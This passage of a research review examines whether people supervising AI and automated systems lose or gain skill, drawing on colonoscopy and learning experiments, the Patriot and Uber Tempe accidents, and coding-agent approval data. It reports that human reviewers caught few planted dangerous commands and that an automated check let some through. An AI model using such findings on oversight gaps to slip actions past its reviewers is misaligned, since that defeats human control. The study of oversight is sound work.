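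In the three months or so before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations done without the software (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and the drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

It is less clear whether the doctors missed anything dangerous. They found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063 compared with 0.062), but these growths are so rare that the study could have missed a drop of nearly half.

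### Why the cause is uncertain

A detection rate can fall because doctors miss more adenomas or because fewer patients have them. All four centres introduced the software, so there was no clinic without it for comparison.

At the same time, on 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. The new patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, especially since the records gave no reason for more than a third of the unaided examinations.

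Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who suggests that the heavier workload may have left doctors tired or short of time and doubts that such experienced people could lose real skill in three months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. The centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest drops. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

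On days with the software, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills AI had already weakened. But the rate would also have fallen on days with and without the software if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

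Disuse is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors did almost as many unaided examinations in the second period as in the first. If AI did cause the drop, it probably did so by changing their habits. They may have started to wait for the software to mark something instead of searching the whole image. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists' eyes moved less across the image when they used AI.

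Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors with reliable software may search each frame less closely and pay more attention to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. They recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off. But the Polish doctors already worked without it about half the time, so if their loss of skill was real, such periods were not enough to prevent it.

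In their reply, Budzyń and two of his co-authors call the study "hypothesis-generating" and say the field needs trials to determine whether the effect is real. Their description is fair, because the study found a worrying drop but could not isolate its cause.

### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial tested what happens when doctors stop using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had detection software, while they used it and after they gave it up. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

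| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Neither group was reliably better or worse afterwards than before. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but not one of about five percentage points. These doctors had gained nothing from the software while using it, so they may never have relied on it much. For the less experienced doctors, ordinary learning over the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases could have hidden some loss of skill.

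The Norwegian and Polish results could both be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once people stop using AI. When the Polish doctors' unaided performance fell, they were still using the software on other days. Like them, most overseers continue to work with the system they supervise.

A Japanese study is more encouraging. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues analyzed 4,712 examinations over three years at a hospital that had installed detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms. The study included 53 endoscopists, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The researchers drew a learning curve for each group of doctors from a running tally of its results. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the software arrived kept improving, even in rooms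 without it. Those who had started below 25% improved with the software, but their unaided performance stayed about the same.

No group of doctors went without AI for the whole three years, so the better ones might have improved anyway. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, also notes that the study team included developers of the software. The editorial contrasts the result with the drop in the Polish study. It wrongly says that drop was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, when every doctor in that study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

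Henry and East raised a different objection in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026). In the Japanese study, doctors found 31 invasive cancers without the software and 16 with it. Henry and East suggest that the software may draw doctors' attention away from serious growths and towards trivial ones. In the *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers say that these cancers averaged about two centimetres across, a size at which the software would be unlikely to make a difference. They think unmeasured differences between the two groups of patients are a more likely explanation. If so, those differences could also have hidden a loss of skill.

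Doctors may also learn better if they have AI from the start. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish endoscopists who had trained using detection software to three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations each, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, so the software may have taught them to be more thorough. But with only three doctors in each group, the difference could easily be due to the individual doctors rather than their training.

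### Experiments that take AI away

Randomised experiments avoid many of these problems because they assign people at random to work with or without AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people for three such experiments. In the first two, people solved fraction problems either alone or with a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

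In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. Part of this difference probably comes from how the researchers excluded participants. They removed people who had solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the remaining control participants were probably better at fractions to begin with.

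The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The AI group scored 71% and the control group 77%, a smaller but still statistically reliable difference. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The third experiment used reading comprehension. Liu and colleagues report that AI reduced both performance and persistence across the series.

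How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access to the AI said they used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the problems when later working alone. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about as many as the control group. But people chose how to use the AI. Those who had access but didn't use it solved 89%, well above the control group, though neither group had any help. They were probably already more able or more motivated, which the short test of easy fractions had not shown. Some of the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints may have the same cause.

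The AI group may not have lost any skill they already had. The control group practised on 11 problems and saw the correct solution after each mistake, while many people with AI got little practice. Nobody's pay depended on getting the answers right, and an overseer with a patient or a reputation to protect might be less inclined to give up.

An experiment at Anthropic tested a skill closer to oversight. In *How AI impacts skill formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The largest gap was on questions about debugging, or finding out why code does not work. The AI group did not finish the tasks reliably faster.

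Programmers who let the assistant write the code tended to score below 40%, while those who asked it to explain concepts, or questioned it about code it had written, tended to score 65% or more. As in Liu and colleagues' study, the programmers chose these approaches themselves. But the two halves were assigned at random, and the average difference between them was in the ability a programmer needs to supervise a coding agent.

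In the four-week MIT misinformation study described earlier, the 67 participants' accuracy on new items without help fell about 15% by the last week. This compares the same people over time, so boredom or harder items could have contributed. Still, the study shows that people can get better answers from an AI for weeks without learning to produce them on their own.

### Novices who learned from AI

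*Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that AI made medical students better at unaided diagnosis. The researchers ran two field experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital with students who had never read scans. After an hour's lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, the students judged whether growths in 30 lung scans were cancerous. An AI system highlighted each growth and estimated the probability of cancer. It was right in 25 of the 30 cases.

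The second experiment tested how well 240 students judged scans without AI. One group had the AI's input for the first 15 scans, another had it only during the workshop, and a control group never had it. On the last 15 scans, which everyone judged alone, the control group was right 78% of the time, the workshop group 82%, and the group that had practised with the AI 88%.

The students who had practised with AI caught more cancers than the control group, and their cancer diagnoses were right more often. They had therefore become better at telling cancerous growths from harmless ones, not just readier to suspect cancer. Their mistakes also overlapped less, so second opinions from them would be more useful. Simulated panels of three students, deciding by majority vote, were right 93% of the time when the students had practised with AI, compared with 82% for the control group.

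The benefits of training with AI were less clear in the first experiment, which had 336 students. Those who had AI in the workshop but not afterwards were right 71% of the time, compared with 68% for those who never had it. The published averages imply that they caught fewer cancers (about 75% instead of 79%) but also wrongly suspected cancer in fewer harmless growths (about 32% instead of 42%). Their d′, which measures how well they told cancers from harmless growths, was only slightly higher (about 1.1 instead of 1.0), so much of the difference was that they diagnosed cancer less readily.

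The same experiment also measured how well students checked the AI. Seeing AI in the training workshop made students better at recognising when it was right, but no better at catching its errors. Among students who had AI for all 30 scans, those who had also had it in the workshop rejected 65% of its wrong predictions and 16% of its right ones, while those whose workshop had no AI rejected 67% and 23%. Their d′, a measure of how well they told wrong predictions from right ones, was about 1.4 with AI in the workshop and 1.2 without it.

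These students were complete beginners, so they had little skill to lose and much to learn. They took the final test in the same session as their practice. The AI was also less accurate than the best radiologists. He and colleagues estimate that experienced radiologists are right 78% to 93% of the time on comparable scans.

### Learning from systems stronger than any human

Games offer a longer record of people learning from systems that outperform them. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. Strong Go programs soon became publicly available, and professionals could use them to see how each alternative move would have changed their chances of winning.

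*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used such a program to evaluate 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Their moves improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves. Choi and colleagues' study of about 750,000 professional moves likewise found fewer and smaller errors after a strong program became public. The improvement was largest early in the game, when it is hardest to calculate what will follow.

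Professionals had become stronger than their predecessors, but the programs improved much faster. In October 2017, DeepMind reported that a new version, AlphaGo Zero, had beaten the version that defeated Lee by 100 games to none. In terms of the inequality, T rose, but an overseer who had to judge the machine's moves unaided would still have fallen further behind.

Go players also had unusually good conditions for learning. In tournaments they had to choose every move themselves, and afterwards they could compare their choices with the program's. They could trust its advice nearly all the time. An overseer has to learn from a system while watching for its mistakes, which is harder.

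Researchers have tried to teach top chess players ideas from a superhuman AI system. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, for ideas that did not appear in human games. They kept only those that another AI system could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

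This shows that even people at the top of their field can learn from a system that surpasses them. But the experiment had only four players and no comparison group to show how much they would have improved through practice alone. The researchers also deliberately chose teachable ideas. Learning to find a few new kinds of move is much less than learning to play like AlphaZero, and the experiment gives little evidence of how much of the system's knowledge people could absorb.

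### What decides the direction

The most plausible explanation for these conflicting results is that people learn when they still do the difficult part of the work. When a chatbot gives the answer to a fraction problem, the student has nothing left to practise, but a student who is given a probability of cancer still has to look at the scan and decide. He and colleagues think this mental effort is probably why their students learned.

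Liu and colleagues describe a randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school pupils who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to guide pupils through the problems reduced the harm. The pupils did not choose which version to use, so differences in motivation cannot easily explain the result.

If effort is what matters, attempting a task before seeing the AI's answer should help. The Go players did this in every tournament game. But none of the experiments described here randomly assigned people to either attempt the task first or see the AI's answer first, so they can't show how much the order matters by itself.

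The effect of AI probably also depends on what people would have learned without it. Liu and colleagues' control group saw the right solution after each mistake, so a chatbot could have taught them little more. The Chinese students who worked alone seem to have had no such feedback, and for them even an imperfect AI was a useful source of information. A trainee with a good teacher may therefore have more to lose from AI than a trainee without one.

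People who are already skilled may find it easier to learn from AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. For most users, skill grew more slowly when their practice fit a pattern that the paper associates with using AI in place of one's own effort. The pattern was not linked to slower growth among users who had qualified for elite contests. This resembles the Japanese result, in which only the better endoscopists improved without the software. Neither study can show whether skill made the difference or whether skilled people are more determined to learn.

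Organisations may not notice whether working with AI is building or weakening their staff's skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that it is much easier to observe people using existing skills than to observe whether they are forming new ones. A programmer who is learning from her AI agent and one who is becoming dependent on it may submit equally good code, so an organisation would have to test them without the agent to tell them apart.

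It is also unclear whether these effects last. Liu and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Shen and Tamkin all tested people in a single session. A loss of six percentage points after 15 minutes could disappear after a day's practice or grow over years of daily use. The Japanese and Norwegian studies ran for years but did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign trainees to learn with or without AI for a year or more, then test how well they work alone and how many of the system's errors they catch.

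## What accident reports and usage records show about trained supervisors

Accident reports and usage records show what trained people do in real work, but not how often supervision succeeds. Accident reports mostly cover failures, because when an overseer stops an error in time, there is usually no accident to investigate. Usage records cover uneventful work too, but they count approvals and interruptions, usually without recording whether the system was wrong.

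### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Three aircrew died, according to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*

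*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is a first-hand account of the Patriot system and the people who ran it. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the shootings.

The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Commanders then wanted a second look before any further launch. They left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

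A Patriot missile shot down the F-18 under this new arrangement. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare the launchers, but in automatic mode the first available one fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the Patriot missile's seeker found the F-18 instead.

The crew in the Tornado case made a commission error by acting on a wrong classification. The officer in the second case did not realise what his order would do, either because he lacked knowledge of the system or because he forgot it under pressure. The standby rule was supposed to add human judgement, but it worked only if the people giving orders remembered which mode the system was in.

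According to Hawley, the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used less experienced crews, trained them less, and expected them to trust the system without question. Training focused on getting crews certified for duty, and the Army's own board of inquiry criticised that training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley argues that people trained this way, like the software, cope with standard situations and fail in unusual ones. A crew that fails in the same situations as the system it supervises adds almost nothing to it.

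Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between people who follow a machine without looking at contrary evidence and people who follow it despite knowing of such evidence. They put the Patriot operators closer to the second group, because the operators had noticed that some displays were wrong. This is compatible with Hawley's account, since noticing an odd display does little good if operators have been trained to believe the system anyway.

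After the shootings, the Army added similar incidents to its courses and taught trainees how to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen the courses much, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley reports that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in later tests of Patriot software, particularly in situations that crews had not seen or trained for. In the simulator experiments, too, practice did not reliably prepare people for unfamiliar situations.

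The case cannot prove that better training would have saved the two aircraft, because there were no better-trained crews to compare. Hawley also had a reason to favor this explanation, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992. But he gave that warning 11 years in advance, which makes it stronger evidence than an explanation thought up afterwards. He counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, but that total excludes the times crews rightly held their fire.

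Hawley himself doubts that training is enough. He says he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous system, and he thinks it is unreasonable to expect reliable supervision of this kind. In 2003, the Air Force's immediate remedy was to take away the Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence, rather than to rely on training.

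### The test-car death in Tempe

Uber's operator in Tempe, Arizona, had much more relevant training. On the evening of 18 March 2018, her test car was driving itself when it hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the software to delay emergency braking by one second and relied on the operator to step in. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before impact.

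The operator had completed Uber's three-week training and attended refresher classes. Trainees learned the system's limitations, practised on a closed course with motorised dummies representing pedestrians, including jaywalkers, and had to pass a written test and a driving test. They then drove on public roads with a mentor. Before the crash, she had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors in the crash.

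She could also respond quickly when the system alerted her. About 19 minutes before the crash, it warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. But she failed to notice an error that the system did not warn her about. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to start reacting to the pedestrian, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or soften the impact.

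The board called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Moray's objection that a missed failure does not prove complacency is weak here, because the car was experimental, Uber expected it to make mistakes, and she spent 34% of the time it was moving looking down towards the phone. But her attention did not fade over the drive, unlike that of people in the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited. The show was streaming for the whole trip, and her longest look away, 26.5 seconds, came more than 20 minutes before the crash. She seems to have decided from the start that the car did not need constant watching. We cannot tell from the investigation how much of that decision was due to automation and how much to the ordinary temptation to use a phone at the wheel.

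Uber could dismiss operators for using a phone while operating a car, and a camera in each car faced the operator. But supervisors rarely watched the videos, usually only after someone reported a violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, so the Tempe operator was probably not unusual. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her videos before the crash. Uber had given her a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

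About five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one. The second operator's main job was to record unusual events, but that person could also have spotted the pedestrian, and their presence would have discouraged the driver from watching television.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it brought back the second operator and expanded the training. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. The company cut the maximum speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour and improved the software at the same time, so a better safety record afterwards would not show how much the training had contributed. The crash suggests that the camera system and the second operator mattered more than the training, because the operator in the crash already knew to watch the road but needed a reason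 to keep watching.

### What experienced users of coding agents check

Programmers who supervise coding agents leave much more complete records. By default, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each action, though they could turn on automatic approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with 750 sessions.

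Experienced users checked fewer actions in advance but interrupted the agent more often while it was working. People with about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or someone stops it.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, since someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt. But people interrupt for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in another 17%. Some users interrupted because they had all the help they needed. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

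Longer turns could also explain part of the increase. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions, found that an instruction led to about 5 actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about 12 when the user seemed expert. Expertise in a task is different from experience with the agent. But if turns lengthened by the same proportion when users gained experience with the agent, interruptions would have fallen from about 1 per 100 actions to about 0.75.

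The same study has better evidence that people who delegate more can still supervise well. When a session ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, experts still reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Novices were also far more likely to give up. However, Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. Recovering from a failed test is also easier than noticing an error that no test reveals.

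### Complacency or better-placed attention

A fall in checking is hard to interpret without knowing whether the system deserved more trust. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, a pattern consistent with justified trust. But when customers built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on complex ones. People were apparently not concentrating their attention on the hardest work, although approving each step is also less practical on a long task.

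Reviews of finished code raise the same problem. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. Across 11,429 reviews, they approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient overall.

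Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because a reviewer who had only come to trust the agents more would inspect their code as closely as before. That argument is weak because, by Moray's reasoning, a sensible reviewer inspects a more reliable system less. Better code also gives her less to comment on. The researchers had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that the agents received updates during the study.

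*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up by the same lead author, further weakens the case that reviewers became complacent. It examined about 10,000 of the reviewers' comments and found no decline on four measures of how informative they were. Reviewers wrote fewer comments over time, but the comments stayed about as long and were about as likely to contain a question or a request for a change. However, a reviewer who had started skimming could leave the same record by commenting properly on the few problems she noticed.

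Planting known errors is a better test, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study that did this. The company hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

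Anthropic published this result to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic does not give the share of safe commands that testers rejected, so it is unclear whether they became worse at recognising danger or just more willing to approve. If they rejected 3% of safe commands, the rate at which ordinary users reject requests of all kinds, their overall d′ was about 0.8.

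Ordinary users approve 97% of the agent's commands, but most commands are safe, so this rate alone doesn't show complacency. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans. They seem to focus on what the agent should do, where their own knowledge is most useful, and give little attention to how it does it. This is a reasonable way to get work done, but a good plan can still include a destructive command.

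Giving up individual approvals may therefore reduce safety only slightly, because the approvals caught so few dangerous commands. This doesn't show that watching and interrupting catches more. The usage records do not show how many harmful actions experienced users stopped, and the testers' task did not measure it.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers had rejected only 6 of the 116 it let through, so having a person review every command after the check would have caught few of them. In August 2026 the company made this check the default for new sessions on most of its plans. Users now mainly see commands that the check has already blocked. These are more likely to be dangerous, which makes human review more worthwhile, but users get no approval request for the dangerous commands that the check misses.

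### How often systems change and overseers retrain

Uber's test programme allows a rough comparison between the pace of software updates and the pace of retraining. After the Tempe crash, Uber introduced yearly recertification for its operators, but its software changed faster than that. The NTSB described a simulation of the crash in which the software from September 2018, six months after the crash, recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. If changes this large came every six months, an operator who recertified once a year would have up-to-date training for at most half the year.

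Coding agents change even faster. Claude Code users could run the model Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and by early August Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. At that pace, a yearly course would be current for about three months. Anthropic does not employ most of the people who supervise its agent, so any retraining is up to them or their employers. When Anthropic changed the default form of supervision in August, it told users through a notice in the product.

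These comparisons probably overstate the problem, because much of what an overseer knows about a system can remain true after an update. More frequent courses would not have helped in Tempe, where the operator knew enough about the system but wasn't paying attention. They would matter more to someone like the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready, if an update changed what that order did.

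## How well licences and certificates work

Uber wrote its own tests for the people who supervised its cars, and the US Army certified its own Patriot crews. In some other professions, an outside authority decides who may do the work and keeps checking that they are still competent. Some people in these professions also supervise machines, so their licences are an obvious model for licensing AI overseers.

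### What a licence consists of

A full certification regime has five parts: an entry test, a licence that covers only certain work or equipment, a minimum amount of practice, rechecks at set intervals, and an authority that can withdraw the licence. The table shows how this works for airline pilots in Europe, who need a "type rating" for each type of airliner they fly, and for people who operate nuclear reactors in the United States.

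| | Airline pilot (Europe) | Reactor operator (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Flight test on the aircraft type, usually in a simulator | Written exam and operating test |
| Scope | One aircraft type, including close variants | One plant |
| Required practice | Three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days to carry passengers | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months |
| Rechecks | Yearly to renew the rating, and every six months for the airline | Operating test every year, written exam every two years |
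| Withdrawal | Rating lapses without a recheck; authority can suspend or revoke the licence | Licence lasts six years; regulator can suspend or revoke it |

A reactor operator who has worked too few shifts must spend at least 40 hours on shift under supervision before returning to normal duty. In the inequality, required practice limits forgetting (F) and loss through disuse (U), while rechecks identify people who didn't get enough from the practice. Licences' narrow scope deals with obsolete knowledge (S), because a pilot who moves to a different type of aircraft has to train for it.

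It is hard to tell how many accidents licensing rules for airline pilots prevent, because accidents are rare and there are no unlicensed airline pilots for comparison. The evidence is better in medicine, where researchers can compare how many patients die or return to hospital under different doctors.

### Exam scores and patients' survival

Most doctors in the United States must pass a three-part licensing exam, the USMLE, before they can practise. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of 1,744 doctors with deaths among 150,907 hospital patients in Pennsylvania. The patients had heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, strokes or chronic lung disease. When a doctor's score was one standard deviation higher, a patient's odds of dying in hospital were 6% lower (confidence interval 1% to 11%). About 2.7%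 of patients died, so this is a difference of one or two deaths per 1,000 patients.

Exam scores explain little of what happens to patients. All differences between doctors together accounted for about 5% of the variation in patients' risk of death, and differences between hospitals accounted for 12%. Patients of doctors from foreign medical schools had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of US graduates with similar scores. Foreign graduates may face tougher selection for American hospital jobs, which exam scores would not fully capture.

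Some of the researchers work for the organisation that holds the exam data, and that organisation has an interest in showing that the exam is useful. Every doctor in the study had passed the exam, so the study cannot show how patients would have fared with doctors who failed.

After the licensing exam, many doctors take another to become certified in a specialty. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who care for patients in hospital. It compares doctors within the same hospital, across 455,120 stays by mostly elderly patients. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter (confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%). That is roughly three fewer deaths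 per 1,000 stays. By 30 days, the difference in deaths had shrunk to 3.5%.

In the same study, the ratings that doctors received at the end of their specialist training predicted none of the outcomes. For deaths within seven days, the confidence interval for high-rated doctors ran from 5.2% fewer to 10.6% more. Supervisors had watched these doctors at work, yet their ratings predicted outcomes less well than an exam did. An organisation that appoints AI overseers because their managers think well of them could also be relying on a poor predictor of performance.

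None of this shows that preparing for an exam makes anyone a better doctor, since able and diligent people may both score well and treat patients well. A test can still be used to choose overseers, because for that it only has to identify good ones. But certification would raise T, the competence that training adds, only if it made certificate holders better overseers.

### Doctors who had to recertify

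The best test of that comes from a rule change at the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies specialists in adult medicine. Its certificates lasted for life until 1990, when it began issuing certificates that doctors had to renew every ten years. Doctors who already held lifetime certificates did not have to renew them.

Comparing doctors who renewed voluntarily with those who did not would be misleading, because volunteers are probably more conscientious to begin with. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* (Buscemi, Wang and colleagues, 2013) reports that few doctors with lifetime certificates chose to renew, so those who did were an unusual group.

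*Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (2014) avoided most of this self-selection because the year doctors were certified determined whether they had to renew. It compared 956 doctors certified in 1991, who had to renew in 2001, with 974 certified in 1989, who were exempt. The two groups were at almost the same stage of their careers. The researchers compared how the outcomes of each group's patients changed after 2001.

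The main outcome was hospital admissions that better outpatient care might have prevented. These rose from 37.9 to 61.8 per 1,000 patients a year among patients of doctors who had to renew, and from 37.0 to 61.4 among patients of exempt doctors. After adjustment, the difference between the two increases was 0.1 per 1,000, with a confidence interval from 1.7 fewer admissions to 1.9 more, so the requirement is unlikely to have reduced these admissions by more than about 3%. Costs grew by $167 less per patient each year among patients of doctors who had to renew, which could mean that these doctors ordered fewer unnecessary tests or provided less care.

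*Physician Maintenance of Certification Linked to Decreased Health Care Costs* (2014) concludes that its results neither support nor rule out an effect on quality. That is too cautious about preventable admissions, where the confidence interval allows at most a small benefit, but fair about other aspects of care.

In *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, Hayes, Jackson and colleagues compared 71 doctors who had to renew their certificates with 34 who did not, at four hospitals for military veterans. They found no difference on any of ten measures, such as whether patients had their blood pressure under control. This study is weaker because the doctors with lifetime certificates had all qualified earlier, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of the certificate from that of age or experience. Some of the estimates were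 also very imprecise.

Other studies have had mixed results. *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* cites an analysis of 33 studies of recertification, of which 16 linked it to better outcomes, 14 found no association and 3 linked it to worse outcomes. The studies were not good enough to support a firm conclusion.

These results concern an exam that practising doctors take every ten years. More frequent checks might do more, and American medical boards have moved in that direction. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* describes how the anaesthesiologists' board began trialling a new format in 2014, with short questions spread over the year, to help doctors learn and remember as well as to measure what they knew.

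ABIM introduced something similar in 2022. Doctors answer up to 30 questions every three months, may look things up, and find out immediately whether they were right. They pass or fail after five years. ABIM (2025) reports a study of more than 4,000 hospitalists in which patients of the top-scoring quarter were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of the bottom quarter. But the patient outcomes came from the two years before the doctors started answering the questions, so answering them cannot have caused the difference. The scores did identify better doctors about as well as the traditional exam.

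Many regimes require hours of continuing education instead of a test. *Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment as a driver for learning* notes that these requirements get doctors to take part but cannot show that they have become competent, and that doctors who perform poorly are especially bad at judging their own weaknesses. It also cites research in which doctors in states that encourage continuing education scored higher on ABIM's exam. A certificate of attendance would still be weak evidence that an overseer is competent.

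Medical evidence therefore supports using exams to choose people much more than it supports using periodic exams to improve them. It is also mostly about expertise in the task itself. A doctor can score highly on a medical exam and still accept a wrong diagnosis from a machine, as some of the very experienced radiologists did with wrong mammogram ratings.

### Planted weapons in airport scans

Airport security can test monitoring skill during normal work. Screeners look for guns, knives and bombs in X-ray images of baggage, but real threats are rare, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the scan of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the system shows that the weapon was fictitious and records whether she caught it.

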